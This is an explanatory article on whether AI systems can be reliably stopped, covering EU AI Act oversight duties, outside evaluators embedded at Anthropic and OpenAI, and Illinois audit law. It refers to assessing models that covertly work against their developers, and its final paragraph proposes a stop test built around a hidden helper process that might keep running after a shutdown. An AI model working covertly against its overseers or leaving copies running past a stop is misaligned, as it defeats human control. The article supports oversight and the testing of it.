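European law requires a way to stop some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
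- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last point covers the danger of a badly timed stop, which must not leave the records split between two databases. But Article 14 does not specify how often the stop must be tested or what would prove that every copy has stopped running. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could appear to meet that duty by naming a supervisor whose credentials expired last month.

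Article 14 also has a two-person rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers the rule disproportionate. Requiring two people makes sense because the rule covers acting on a match, not stopping the system. If one of them is unavailable, the organisation can't act on the match, so nobody is arrested because of a wrong one.

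The Act's introductory text suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two people's separate verifications automatically. But a log could show two names and two times even if the second person had seen the first one's answer, as almost always happened when the Australian nurses checked medicines. The software could make the checks independent by hiding the first answer until the second person has entered theirs.

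None of these high-risk duties applies yet. After a postponement in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and biometric identification. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, they start on 2 August 2028.

### Could outside evaluators check the stop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, the company he heads, to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how its models behave. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to adopt the approach too.

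By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company computers at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Evaluators with this much access could probably find out whether a shutdown works, but the published terms do not require them to test one.

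OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each will do:

| Assessor | Task | Relation to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Detection could prompt a stop, but does not show that one works |
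| METR | Look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Could find a reason to stop the run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Could notice a missing test, if shutdown is within the scope |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | None stated |

None of the four tasks tests whether OpenAI can stop its systems. thezvi, who welcomes the assessments, also points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

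The limits on conversations could matter as much as the limits on scope. An engineer may know that the stop does not reach one group of servers, but that engineer must be able to tell the assessors. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

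OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any of the most advanced training runs of this type. Evidence that staff can halt the run would belong in this documentation, and it would be stronger if it included the date of the last full test, who gave the order to stop and how long the last copy kept running after that.

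### What Illinois will audit

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires annual outside audits of some AI developers. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

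The auditor mainly checks the company against the safety framework the law requires it to write. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises what the framework must address, including the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as checking compliance with the law's section on these frameworks, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds an assessment of the company's internal controls.

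None of these summaries mentions a test of the ability to shut a system down. If a company promises in its framework to run a full stop test every quarter, the auditor can ask for the results. If the company writes only that it "maintains shutdown procedures", a written procedure may be enough to pass. A company that promises less therefore gives its auditor less to check, unless the state sets a minimum.

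Neither the evaluators nor the auditors are therefore required to test a stop, but either could easily ask for one. An evaluator could start a harmless agent that launches a helper on another server, without telling the engineers about the helper, and then ask the person on duty to stop everything. The evaluator would then check the server company's records to see whether the helper was still running.
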